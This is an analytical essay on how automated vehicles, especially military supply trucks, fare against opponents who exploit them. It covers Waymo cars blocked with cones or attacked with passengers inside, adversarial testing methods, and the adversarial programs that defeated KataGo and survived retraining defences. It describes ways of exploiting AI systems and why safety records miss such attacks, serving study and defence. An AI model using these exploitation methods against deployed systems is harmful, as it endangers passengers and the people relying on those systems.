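An outcome is stable if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Leaving aside choices made at random, this game has two stable outcomes. Either the vehicle goes and the other driver waits, or the reverse. The two sides only need a way to pick one, and right of way provides it. Once the car with priority goes, the other driver waits out of self-interest, because they would lose 100 by going too.

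In the hostile version, the other side's payoff is the negative of the vehicle's.

| Hostile version | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle goes** | −100, 100 | 1, −1 |
| **Vehicle waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the vehicle goes, the opponent now does best by going too, since it then gains 100 instead of losing 1. Right of way does not protect the vehicle, because the opponent is not trying to avoid a crash. The vehicle can guarantee itself 0 only by waiting. This is true every time it considers moving, so its safest choice is to wait for ever.

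The opponent may not need to move to stop the vehicle. Consider a vehicle that assigns a payoff of 1 to a successful merge and −100 to a crash. If the opponent goes with probability q, the vehicle's average payoff from going is 1 − 101q, which is negative once q is above 1 in 101. The vehicle will therefore stay put if it estimates a 1% chance of being rammed.

Real opponents also risk damage and injury in a collision. If their loss is K, ramming is still worthwhile as long as K is below 101. A driver in the other car might hold back, but someone steering a cheap machine by remote control probably would not. The vehicle cannot distinguish between the two, so a bluff works as well as a real threat.

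The table for the hostile case assumes that a waiting vehicle is never hit and that it can wait forever without penalty. Both assumptions favour the vehicle, and both are reasonable on a road, where a wait lasts seconds. In war, the opponent gets either a crash or an immobilised vehicle, and the vehicle's software only determines which.

A more detailed game gives a similar answer. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) models two cars meeting at a one-lane bridge as a tree of about 2.6 million positions. Each car earns less the longer it takes to cross, and the strategy that hurts the other most is to block it indefinitely.

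### Road users who know the car will stop

People can take advantage of a cautious vehicle without being hostile. In the road version of the game, a driver who knows the vehicle will always wait should always go. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this reasoning to people crossing the street, and Millard-Ball's earlier *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) summarises it for a general audience.

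Millard-Ball models pedestrians crossing in front of cars as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today pedestrians usually give way, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. An automated vehicle is never drunk and follows the law, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity" as long as it can see far enough and brake in time. Millard-Ball writes that a good way to win at chicken is to be a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, and automated vehicles cannot behave like that.

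He expected automated vehicles to be slow in dense city centres as a result, and thought planners might respond by putting fences along the pavement or by designing streets for walking. UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, reported his further conclusion that this strategic disadvantage could hold back adoption. The model is a thought experiment without field data, and its pedestrians are not hostile. They are in a hurry and want the vehicle to stop briefly so they can get past.

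Experiments suggest that people learn this quickly. Cooper and colleagues paid online volunteers to drive a car across their virtual bridge 20 times, and paid more for faster crossings. In the control group, the automated car always backed off to avoid a collision. About 85% of all participants forced the automated car to give up its right of way at least once, and those in the control group tended to do so at every opportunity once they found that it worked. Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair.

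For the other group, the researchers programmed the automated car to retaliate. After each offence it honked through the next round and held the human up for about 18 seconds, and most participants stopped bullying after a few rounds. Retaliation works here because the participants want to cross, but delay does not punish an opponent who wants to keep the vehicle on the bridge.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried a different remedy on a real vehicle, a small passenger pod. Its software became more likely to yield as a pedestrian got closer but always kept a small chance of not yielding, so that people could not count on it yielding. In the equivalent strategy for the road version of the merge game, each side would go at random about once in 101 meetings, causing a crash roughly once in 10,000. That risk deters people who fear a crash, but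 it gives an opponent who wants one a chance to cause it.

The 27 volunteers made 20 crossings each and won 57% of the contested moments. They behaved as if a collision would be no worse than a delay of about three seconds, probably because a pod moving at no more than 0.2 metres per second was hardly frightening. Three times, the operator riding in the pod had to make an emergency stop. Each volunteer involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose, and would have been less aggressive if nobody had been there to stop the pod.

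Evidence from real roads is less clear. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's vehicles to study drivers who changed lanes closely in front of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in the 706 cases in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in the 3,172 cases in front of a nearby human driver. Most of the difference remained among cars at similar speeds.

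This fits Millard-Ball's prediction, but Alhuraish and colleagues offer a second explanation. Drivers may have noticed that Waymo's cars brake reliably and correctly judged that a shorter gap is safe enough. Few of these drivers seem to have wanted a collision. The median car cutting in was travelling 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was opening. Gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were also rarer in front of a Waymo (9.1% of cases) than in front of a human (14.4%).

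What people know about the vehicle may matter most. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reviews earlier experiments on gaps between cars. Drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles in two experiments, and in both the researchers had told them how the vehicles behave. Studies that did not tell drivers this found no significant difference. An armed opponent would set out to learn how the vehicles behave.

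### Hostility without an army

In 2019, the engineer Robert Marks argued in Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI in War* that, terrorism aside, nobody was trying to game a self-driving car and make it crash, whereas an enemy would always look for a way to disable a military system. People have since started to game robotaxis, though nearly always to stop them rather than make them crash.

In 2023, activists in San Francisco protested against the growing fleets of robotaxis by disabling the cars with traffic cones, which required no hacking or technical knowledge. The protest shows that a vehicle that halts when it is unsure can be easy to immobilise. But the activists wanted the cars to stand still, so the protest is not evidence that the software would fail against someone trying to cause a crash.

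The stakes are higher when the car carries passengers, as in several cases Griffith describes in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a New York Times report. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and harassed the woman inside while the car waited for them to move. In January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people, and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support staff stayed on the phone but would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, he stepped back, and the car drove off before the police arrived.

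Much the same happened in the early hours of 9 May 2026, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, a Chinese-language summary of San Francisco Chronicle reporting. Two men blocked a Waymo at a traffic light and smashed its windscreen with the passenger inside. A remote assistant noticed that the car was not moving and called the police. The passenger pleaded with the assistant to move the car, but the assistant refused because the way was blocked.

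The software did what its developers intended in these attacks, and the attackers used that behaviour against the passengers. The cases do not show that a human driver would always have done better. Griffith writes that a taxi driver would have driven away from Fulop's attacker. But another passenger, who was in a Waymo when five people on e-bikes surrounded it in Los Angeles, told the Times that he felt safer without a driver. According to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), he thought a human driver might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his phone or wallet. Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence", which is believable for a fleet that covers about 4 million miles a week.

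In June 2025, protesters in Los Angeles painted and burned Waymo's cars during demonstrations against immigration raids. Crowds burn ordinary cars too, so the fires are weak evidence about automated driving. But Waymo's last resort was to suspend its service downtown, and an army delivering supplies to the front cannot stop sending vehicles to places where people attack them.

The Denver case is the most useful because one man repeated the same act. Waymo began service there in September 2026. By late November the police had linked him to at least 30 incidents in which he egged its cars, often after trapping them behind cones (Attack of the Fanboy, *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*). His car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for a rival service (Police1, *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times*, 2026). Waymo took each car out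 of service for cleaning, at a total cost of about $2,000, and asked the police to pursue seven of the incidents. The district attorney's office at first saw no crime because the eggs had done no lasting damage, but it later began collecting evidence of damage.

The man is an irritant, and nobody has reported an injury. But his method kept working against a fleet of more than 100 vehicles for nearly three months, and the legal deterrent that road safety depends on was slow to appear. A taxi stuck behind cones has not crashed, so the incident would not show up in the crash rates that make up Waymo's safety record. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* compares the eggings with more than 270 million driverless miles, and by that measure they hardly count. But the mileage measures how well the vehicles avoid collisions, and the Denver man was not trying to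 cause one.

### The safe stop in combat

In all these cases the vehicle made some form of safe stop. On public roads, stopping is a sensible last resort. A vehicle pulls over or halts in its lane if a sensor fails or it leaves its operational design domain. A stationary car cannot run anybody over, other drivers can see it and go round, and a recovery crew can collect it.

Stopping causes some trouble even when other road users mean no harm. Earlier research reviewed in *Walking with Robots* (2026) found that self-driving cars often stop for no visible reason, which leaves other drivers unsure whether the car is yielding to them. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor contacted the state about the role of Waymo's cars in the city's traffic jams on 4 July 2026. The harm in these cases is delay, and the people delayed still want to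 avoid hitting the car.

In combat, a halted supply truck may be what the opponent wants. It is an easy target, the opponent can capture its cargo, and on a narrow road it stops every vehicle behind it. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, reject halting as the general answer for military systems. Classical safety engineering makes a system stop when it meets conditions engineers did not validate it for. They accept that this suits many civilian uses, but argue that in defence it is often better to carry on with reduced abilities, because "inaction can itself be a mission failure".

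The merge game shows when this is right. Here the vehicle's payoff for waiting changes from 0 to −h, where h is its loss from being immobilised, and the opponent gains h. If h is 20, the vehicle should still wait and lose 20. If h is 150, because a halted truck would expose a whole convoy to fire, the vehicle should go, since it would then lose at most 100. Either way, the opponent can be sure of inflicting the smaller of the two losses. Better driving software may not change that, but an army can reduce one of the losses, for example by sending an escort that can recover halted trucks.

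Somebody has to decide how large h is, and h can change within an hour. Sofia and colleagues want the software to adjust how much risk it accepts while it is running, with separate modes for before, during and after a mission, and they suggest simulation tests for military autonomy. A road developer can argue for one level of acceptable risk in advance, but a military safety case would have to cover every level the software might choose and the rule for choosing between them. The proposal is an argument rather than a finding, because the white paper includes no worked case or measurements and fortiss offers itself as a partner for this kind of work.

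The strongest objection is that the person in the road may be a civilian. The 100 in the game represents only the loss of a truck. If the person is a child, or a villager forced to stand there, driving on means the loss of a life, and no ordinary cargo makes h that large. Waymo's staff made the same judgment in San Francisco when they refused to move a car with a person next to it. For a taxi company that was surely right, however frightening the wait was for the passengers.

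Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and Article 50 requires an army to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Such doubt will be common if a vehicle's software cannot tell a fighter in ordinary clothes from a bystander. An opponent can exploit this by appearing to be a civilian, which the ban on perfidy may not cover if no one is aboard the truck.

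One option is to leave the decision to a person. Sofia and colleagues write that humanitarian law requires meaningful human control over the use of force, and that operators must be able to intervene, override or abort in time. A remote operator with a good camera might recognise a frightened family where the software detects only an obstacle. But the operator needs a radio link, which an opponent can jam. For periods without human control, Sofia and colleagues recommend a "cautious by default" fallback that engineers specify beforehand and that returns control to the operator when the link comes back.

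This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their warning about inaction, since the most cautious thing a truck can do beside a person is stop. But caution does not always require stopping. Sofia and colleagues also want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission on their own when communications fail, and a truck could do this by turning round and driving back the way it came. If the opponent has also blocked the road behind it, the truck can only stop or drive at somebody.

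## What does a record without failures prove against an opponent who searches for one?

An opponent who blocks the road exploits a known weakness, since an automated vehicle stops for people. Other weaknesses are at first unknown to both sides. A truck may drive well through every situation its developers try and still fail in one that nobody has imagined, perhaps an unusual mix of speed, gap and low sun. Developers run many tests to find such failures, and a long run without one reassures them. How much it should reassure them depends on who chooses the situations the truck meets later.

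### The rule of three

If a vehicle's true failure rate is p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent trials without a failure. Statisticians usually take the upper limit on p to be the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", a hundred trials without a failure put the rate below about 3% at 95% confidence, and ten thousand put it below about 0.03%.

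Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this logic to driving in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would therefore have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to it.

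The rule holds only if the trials are independent, so ten thousand laps of one test track are much weaker evidence than ten thousand different journeys. The trials must also be a random sample of the encounters the vehicle will face in service. A bound of 0.03% applies only to situations sampled the same way as the trials, whereas an armed opponent looks for situations in which the vehicle fails.

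### Sampling for a flaw and searching for it

Suppose a truck has a single flaw that makes it fail in 1 of every 100,000 situations. Ten thousand random tests will miss the flaw about 90% of the time, because 0.99999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.905. The developers then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%, since the true rate is 0.001%. If the truck met 1,000 random situations on each journey in ordinary traffic, it would fail about once in 100 journeys.

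The statistics from a record without failures are sound for situations that trucks meet by chance, but an opponent can search for a flaw. If the flaw causes a failure in 1 in 100,000 situations, an opponent who can try 100,000 situations has about a 63% chance of finding it. The opponent can then recreate the situation whenever a truck comes past, which raises the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 1.

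| Random situations tried | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The top row favours the defender. An opponent who can experiment only on passing trucks may get a hundred tries, and each one takes time and risks return fire. An opponent who has captured a truck, or who can buy a commercial vehicle with similar software, can make many more. A safety argument therefore needs an estimate of how many attempts the opponent can make, which a crash rate does not include. The table also assumes blind guessing, whereas a competent opponent learns from near misses.

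*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared targeted with random interference in game-playing programs. An adversary removed some of the moves available to programs that had learned simplified poker by playing against themselves. Choosing which moves to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training. A truck on a road faces vastly more states, but the trend comes from a single family of card games, so it suggests that targeting would have a larger advantage against vehicles but can't be used to estimate how much larger.

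Repairing the flaws that tests uncover helps less than it seems to. If a truck has a thousand separate flaws, each present in 1 in 10 million situations, together they cause a failure in 1 in 10,000 situations. Ten thousand random tests will find about one flaw on average, and fixing it removes a thousandth of the risk on the road. An opponent who then makes ten thousand random tries still has a 63% chance of finding one of the other 999, almost the same as before the repair.

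In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, argue that the combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions are too numerous to test even a representative sample. They add that nobody is likely to know the right sampling distribution, "even in the absence of an adversary".

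Armed forces already accept some risks they cannot measure by counting failures. Before fielding equipment that contains explosives or other energetic materials, analysts typically show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing the stricter limit through testing alone would take 30 million trials without a failure, so analysts instead build an argument from all the available evidence. That precedent is encouraging, but an opponent can learn which conditions make a system fail and then create them, which explosives cannot do.

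### Testing dangerous moments more often

Most driving is uneventful, so most test miles teach developers little. Accelerated testing exposes the vehicle to dangerous encounters far more often than it would meet them on the road, then corrects for the difference by importance sampling. Let p(x) be how often a situation x occurs naturally and q(x) how often it occurs in the test. Each failure in the test counts with weight p(x)/q(x), and the average over all tests estimates the failure rate on the road.

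In an invented example, a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of 100,000 encounters on the road, but developers stage it in half of their 2,000 tests. The vehicle crashes in 20 of the 1,000 cut-ins and in none of the other tests. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.00002 / 2,000, or 2 in 10 million encounters. Ordinary driving would take about 100 million encounters to produce 20 crashes.

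Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. In a highway simulation, the surrounding cars drove naturally most of the time and made a hostile manoeuvre at selected moments. The researchers report that this cut the test miles needed by several orders of magnitude without biasing the estimate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data so that the surrounding cars learned from the rare dangerous ones. The researchers then tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated cars added through augmented reality. Their evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

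For road vehicles this is a large practical gain, but it depends on p(x), which the researchers take from recorded driving. An armed opponent chooses p(x). In the invented example, an opponent who cuts in at every encounter raises the natural frequency from 0.00001 to 1, and the crash rate rises from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 50. The vehicle and the test results stay the same, so all of the difference comes from the weights.

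An army could still use the 1 in 50 figure, because it describes how the vehicle copes with a cut-in no matter who makes it. But that figure is itself an average over many kinds of cut-in. If all 20 crashes happened at one combination of speed and gap, an opponent who learned that combination could cause a crash every time.

If a situation is missing from the recordings, p(x) is zero and the weight is zero too. A failure there adds nothing to the estimate, and a test built from recorded traffic will probably never include it. This does little harm on the road, because an event absent from a very large sample of traffic is rare, but an armed opponent has a reason to look for such events.

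### Likely failures and any failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several tasks that testers often treat as one. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise and the movements of nearby people.

- *Falsification* looks for any x that makes the system fail.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that make it fail.
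- *Failure probability estimation* adds up p(x) over every x that makes it fail.

Falsification, the search for any failure, can be done without p(x), the probability distribution over scenarios. Finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure both require p(x). The best-known method for finding the most likely failure is adaptive stress testing, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets out. Accelerated testing is a method for estimating the probability of failure.

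In adaptive stress testing, a learning program searches for failures by controlling everything around the vehicle. In one example, an automated car approaches a crosswalk from 35 metres away at 11.2 m/s while a pedestrian walks towards the road. The program controls the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors at every moment. It receives a heavy penalty if a run ends without a collision. Each step also carries a small penalty, which is larger for unlikely steps. Any collision therefore scores better than no collision, and the most plausible collision scores best.

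Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, which is what road engineers want to know. If that failure has a probability of 1 in a billion, no other single failure is more likely, and the developers know which one to fix first. Ranking failures by likelihood is misleading in war. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian either when the pedestrian hesitates and then steps out, which happens once in 10,000 crossings, or when the pedestrian takes a precise series of steps that would occur by chance once in 10 billion. Adaptive stress testing finds the hesitation. Once the developers have fixed it, the car is much safer for the public, but an opponent who knows the series of steps can still perform it on demand.

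Koren and colleagues caution that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can settle on a failure that is not the most likely one. Roughly accurate models of pedestrians exist, but a model of an opponent would have to assign probabilities to choices the opponent has not yet made.

Falsification comes closest to what an opponent does, because an opponent cares only whether an attack works. But testers cannot simply drop p(x), because a search with no limit on x soon returns failures that no vehicle could avoid, such as a boulder landing on the roof. In road tests, p(x) removes these failures, which are very rare on the road. A military test would instead have to limit x to what the opponent is able to do. Some road tools also penalise simulated drivers who break traffic law, as Corso and colleagues note, and a military tester would have to remove that penalty.

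A falsification search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because its value depends on how good the search was. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) proves that when testers know nothing about the machine, methods that cover the same situations but sample them with different frequencies are equally efficient on average. In that case, concentrating on the situations that look dangerous gives no general advantage.

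The theorem averages over every conceivable machine, including unrealistic ones whose failures follow no pattern. Failures in real vehicles tend to cluster, and a near miss often lies close to a crash, so knowing the vehicle speeds up the search. This should favour the developers, who know their own software best, but it also means that an opponent gains a lot from obtaining a copy of it.

### The average and the worst case

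Game theory has a measure suited to an opponent who searches. Exploitability is how much a system loses against the opponent best suited to beating it, compared with what a perfect player would lose in the same position. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives the standard definition for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In simplified notation, it can stand next to the average failure rate:

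failure rate(s) = sum over x of p(x) × fail(s, x)

exploitability(s) = max over o of loss(s, o) − v

Here s is the system, x is a situation, o is an opponent's way of playing, and the value v is what s would lose if both sides played perfectly. The failure rate weights each failure by how often its situation occurs. Exploitability does not depend on frequencies, because it is calculated against the worst opponent, however unusual.

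Two players with the same average score can differ widely in exploitability, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Against an opponent who chooses at random, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average, and so does a player who chooses at random with equal probability. Their average scores would not tell them apart, however many games they played against random opponents. Against an opponent who always chooses paper, the first player loses every game and the second still breaks even on average. If a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, their exploitabilities are 1 and 0.

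Testing against a few fixed opponents does not solve the problem either. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such testing can reward brittle programs that have learned those opponents' quirks but remain vulnerable to others.

A vehicle with zero exploitability can still be unsafe. In the merge game, a halted truck loses 20 and a rammed one loses 100. A truck that always waits has an exploitability of zero, since no driving strategy could do better against that opponent, but it still loses 20 every time. A truck that always goes has an exploitability of 80. Exploitability measures only the losses that better software could prevent, and an army would also want to know the losses that the position makes unavoidable.

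Exploitability also measures performance as if every encounter were hostile, but most encounters on a street full of civilians are not. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* notes that perfect defensive play wins less than a program could against imperfect opponents. One compromise it describes, the restricted Nash response, is a strategy for playing against an opponent who follows a known pattern a set share of the time and otherwise plays freely. For vehicles, the known pattern could be recorded traffic. Somebody would still have to choose the share, and a concealed opponent could make that choice wrong.

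The largest practical difficulty is finding the worst opponent. Software can do this exactly for small card games, but not for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, or for road traffic, where situations vary continuously. Researchers therefore train a program to beat the system and measure how well it does. The result is only a lower bound on how exploitable the system is, so a failed attack may mean only that the attacker was weak.

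Attacking a finished system is also easier than building one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker by playing against copies of itself. Solly's opponents changed as it learned, but the attacker trained against a frozen version of Solly, so a much smaller network was enough. Versions of Solly with more training were harder to exploit, although the attacker still earned about 0.25 units a round against them in a small three-player game.

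### Go programs that lose to bad players

The clearest measured case comes from Go, a board game in which software has far surpassed the best humans. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis. By 2022 it had something like a record without failures. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) then trained programs to defeat it.

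Wang and colleagues' attackers could make only the moves open to any player, but the researchers could run a copy of KataGo's neural network on any position. They froze KataGo and trained the attacker on games against it. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

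When the researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program, the new attacker found an unrelated weakness in how KataGo judges large ring-shaped groups of stones. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which examined 4,096 positions per move and played far better than any human. Training this attacker used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. KataGo lost less often when it examined more positions, but at 10 million per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

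Amateurs easily beat the attackers at Go, so a tester who judged opponents by their general strength would have dismissed them. For most of each game it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the decisive capture. If an automated vehicle's software misjudged its situation in the same way, a safe stop triggered by the software's low confidence would come too late.

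Finding the weakness took a lot of computing, but a person could then exploit it without computer help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and, after practice, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server.

### Three attempts at a defence

The natural response is to train a system against opponents built to beat it, and KataGo's developer tried this. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions involving the ring weakness. The known attacker soon lost all 50 games against a recent version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

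Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker until KataGo stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network, which works up from local patterns, in case it was the source of the weakness. They trained what they call the first professional-level Go program built on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

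The table gives the results of fresh attacks on each defended program.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known positions, version of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same version, attacked through a different weakness | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on known positions, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race, attacked by the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
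| Nine-round arms race, attacked by a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

In the arms race, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on, and it also beat the earlier attackers. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring weakness. People see the differences as trivial and defend against every variation in the same way, but KataGo learned each one without learning the general idea.

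The defences increased the computing power that attacks needed. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues had already thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could one day make exploiting KataGo take too much computing power. Tseng and colleagues are more pessimistic, since their attackers often needed only a small fraction of the defender's computing power. The strongest attacker from the arms race used 26% of it. In the later version of their study, published through the AAAI, an association for AI research, Tseng and colleagues again conclude that no defence withstood adaptive attacks. They also cite a program by Wu and colleagues that mixes both network types and resists the ring positions better but remains vulnerable.

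The attackers in Go had a perfect simulator, unlimited rematches and a copy of the defender. An armed opponent may have none of these, which seriously limits the comparison with driving and makes the win rates useless as forecasts for a truck. Other differences favour the Go program, which has a small set of legal moves, sees the whole board and plays at a superhuman level on average. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been one of the easier places to build a robust system.

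The experiments therefore give good evidence that a system with excellent average performance can still be easy to defeat, but little evidence about how long an opponent would need to find such a weakness in a particular vehicle.

### What training against purpose-built opponents has fixed

Training a defender against a fixed attack takes much less computing than finding the attack. In the nine-round experiment, producing the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. An army that learns of a specific trick can probably train its vehicles to handle it. This is worthwhile even if the enemy finds another trick, because each new search takes time and money. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the whole range, but this would require generating varied attackers with much less computing.

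Research in other fields has found similar problems. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut successful attacks at the original weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker, trained from scratch, found a different weak point that accounted for most of that attacker's successes. Retraining also reduced accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%.

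Such losses on ordinary data can be much worse. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes wind-farm controllers trained against adversaries that corrupt sensor readings. After the ninth round of this arms race, one controller could in effect no longer run the farm when the readings were correct. Other controllers regained such skills in later rounds. A truck trained mainly against ambushes might likewise get worse at driving past a school, so its ordinary road tests would need repeating after every round of training.

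Training against a varied population of opponents is a promising alternative to training against the latest one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several such methods in a two-player game, and most produced programs that were harder to exploit than one trained without an adapting opponent. A purpose-built attacker still eventually won more than half its games against every one of them. *DiffFP* (2025) reviews these methods, including one that trains driving software against a group of adversaries, and reports that they often cost more, depend heavily on how the adversaries are tuned, and gain less from each opponent added.

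A developer could still use this work in a safety case by changing the claim. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computing an attacker must use to win reliably. A military developer could report that a skilled team with a copy of the software and a stated budget failed to find a dependable way of stopping the truck. That would be weaker than a failure rate, since a better team might succeed, but it would address an opponent who searches for failures. The developer would have to report the team's effort in full, because readers could not otherwise tell whether the team had searched briefly or at length.

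### One flaw in every vehicle

An average failure rate also does not show whether vehicles fail separately or together. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, so failures could occur across a whole force, perhaps at the same moment. Human drivers seldom make the same mistake in the same place for the same reason.

If each of ten trucks in a convoy has a 1% chance of failing on a trip, the expected number of failures is 0.1, whether or not the trucks fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 100 billion billion if they fail independently, but it could be as high as 1% if they run the same software and meet the same situation. A count of failures per mile cannot show this difference unless somebody also records which failures happened together.

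Robotaxis share software as well, but few people put many of them in the same rare situation. The man in Denver who trapped and egged Waymo's cars came close, since one method worked at least 30 times. In 2018 Sparrow and colleagues described two crashes in which a Tesla using its driver-assistance system ran into a stationary fire engine at about 60 miles an hour. They used the crashes, whose causes investigators had not yet established, to show how hard it is to diagnose a failure. Two crashes this similar are at least consistent with a shared flaw. Nobody had planned them, but an opponent could deliberately repeat such a situation until the army withdrew the vehicles.

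Mixing different software in one fleet would make this harder, and the Go experiments give some idea of how much. The attacker that beat the strongest KataGo also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but poorly against an earlier one. Without retraining, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two programs by other developers, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Human experts, however, adapted the same strategy to beat both programs and several others, which showed that separately built programs that learned in similar ways shared the weakness.

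Using several versions of the software also leaves less test evidence for each one. Ten thousand trials without a failure bound one version's failure rate at about 0.03%. If an army splits those trials evenly among five versions, each gets two thousand, and the bound for each rises to about 0.15%.

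## How long do test results hold once the opponent adapts?

A measured failure rate and a search that found no flaws both describe conditions at the time of the test. Last year's crash rate predicts next year's only while the mix of encounters stays much the same. Suppose 99% of a truck's encounters are easy, with one failure per million, and 1% are hard, with one failure per 10,000. Overall, the truck fails about twice per million encounters. If hard encounters became half of the total, the same truck would fail about 50 times per million.

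### How traffic changes

Traffic usually changes slowly, and mostly for reasons unrelated to automated vehicles. People buy taller cars, cities build cycle lanes, and electric scooters become popular. If the share of hard encounters grew from 1% to 1.1% over a year, the failure rate would rise by about 5%. With a fleet as busy as Waymo's, engineers could gather a lot of evidence of such a change as it happened, then update the software or shrink the operational design domain.

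Conditions can also shift suddenly. In March 2020, pandemic lockdowns sharply reduced traffic on American roads, and some of the people who kept driving drove faster. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, recorded about 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles in 2019 and about 1.34 in 2020. The 2020 rate was about a fifth higher than a forecast based on 2019 would have predicted. But the lockdowns were public, and nobody designed them to expose a weakness in a particular car.

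Some road users react to automated vehicles, such as the drivers who cut in closer in front of Waymo's cars and the man in Denver who kept trapping them, but they are a small part of traffic. An armed opponent adapts to the system, and has more reason to adapt the better the system works.

### Behaviour that responds to the system

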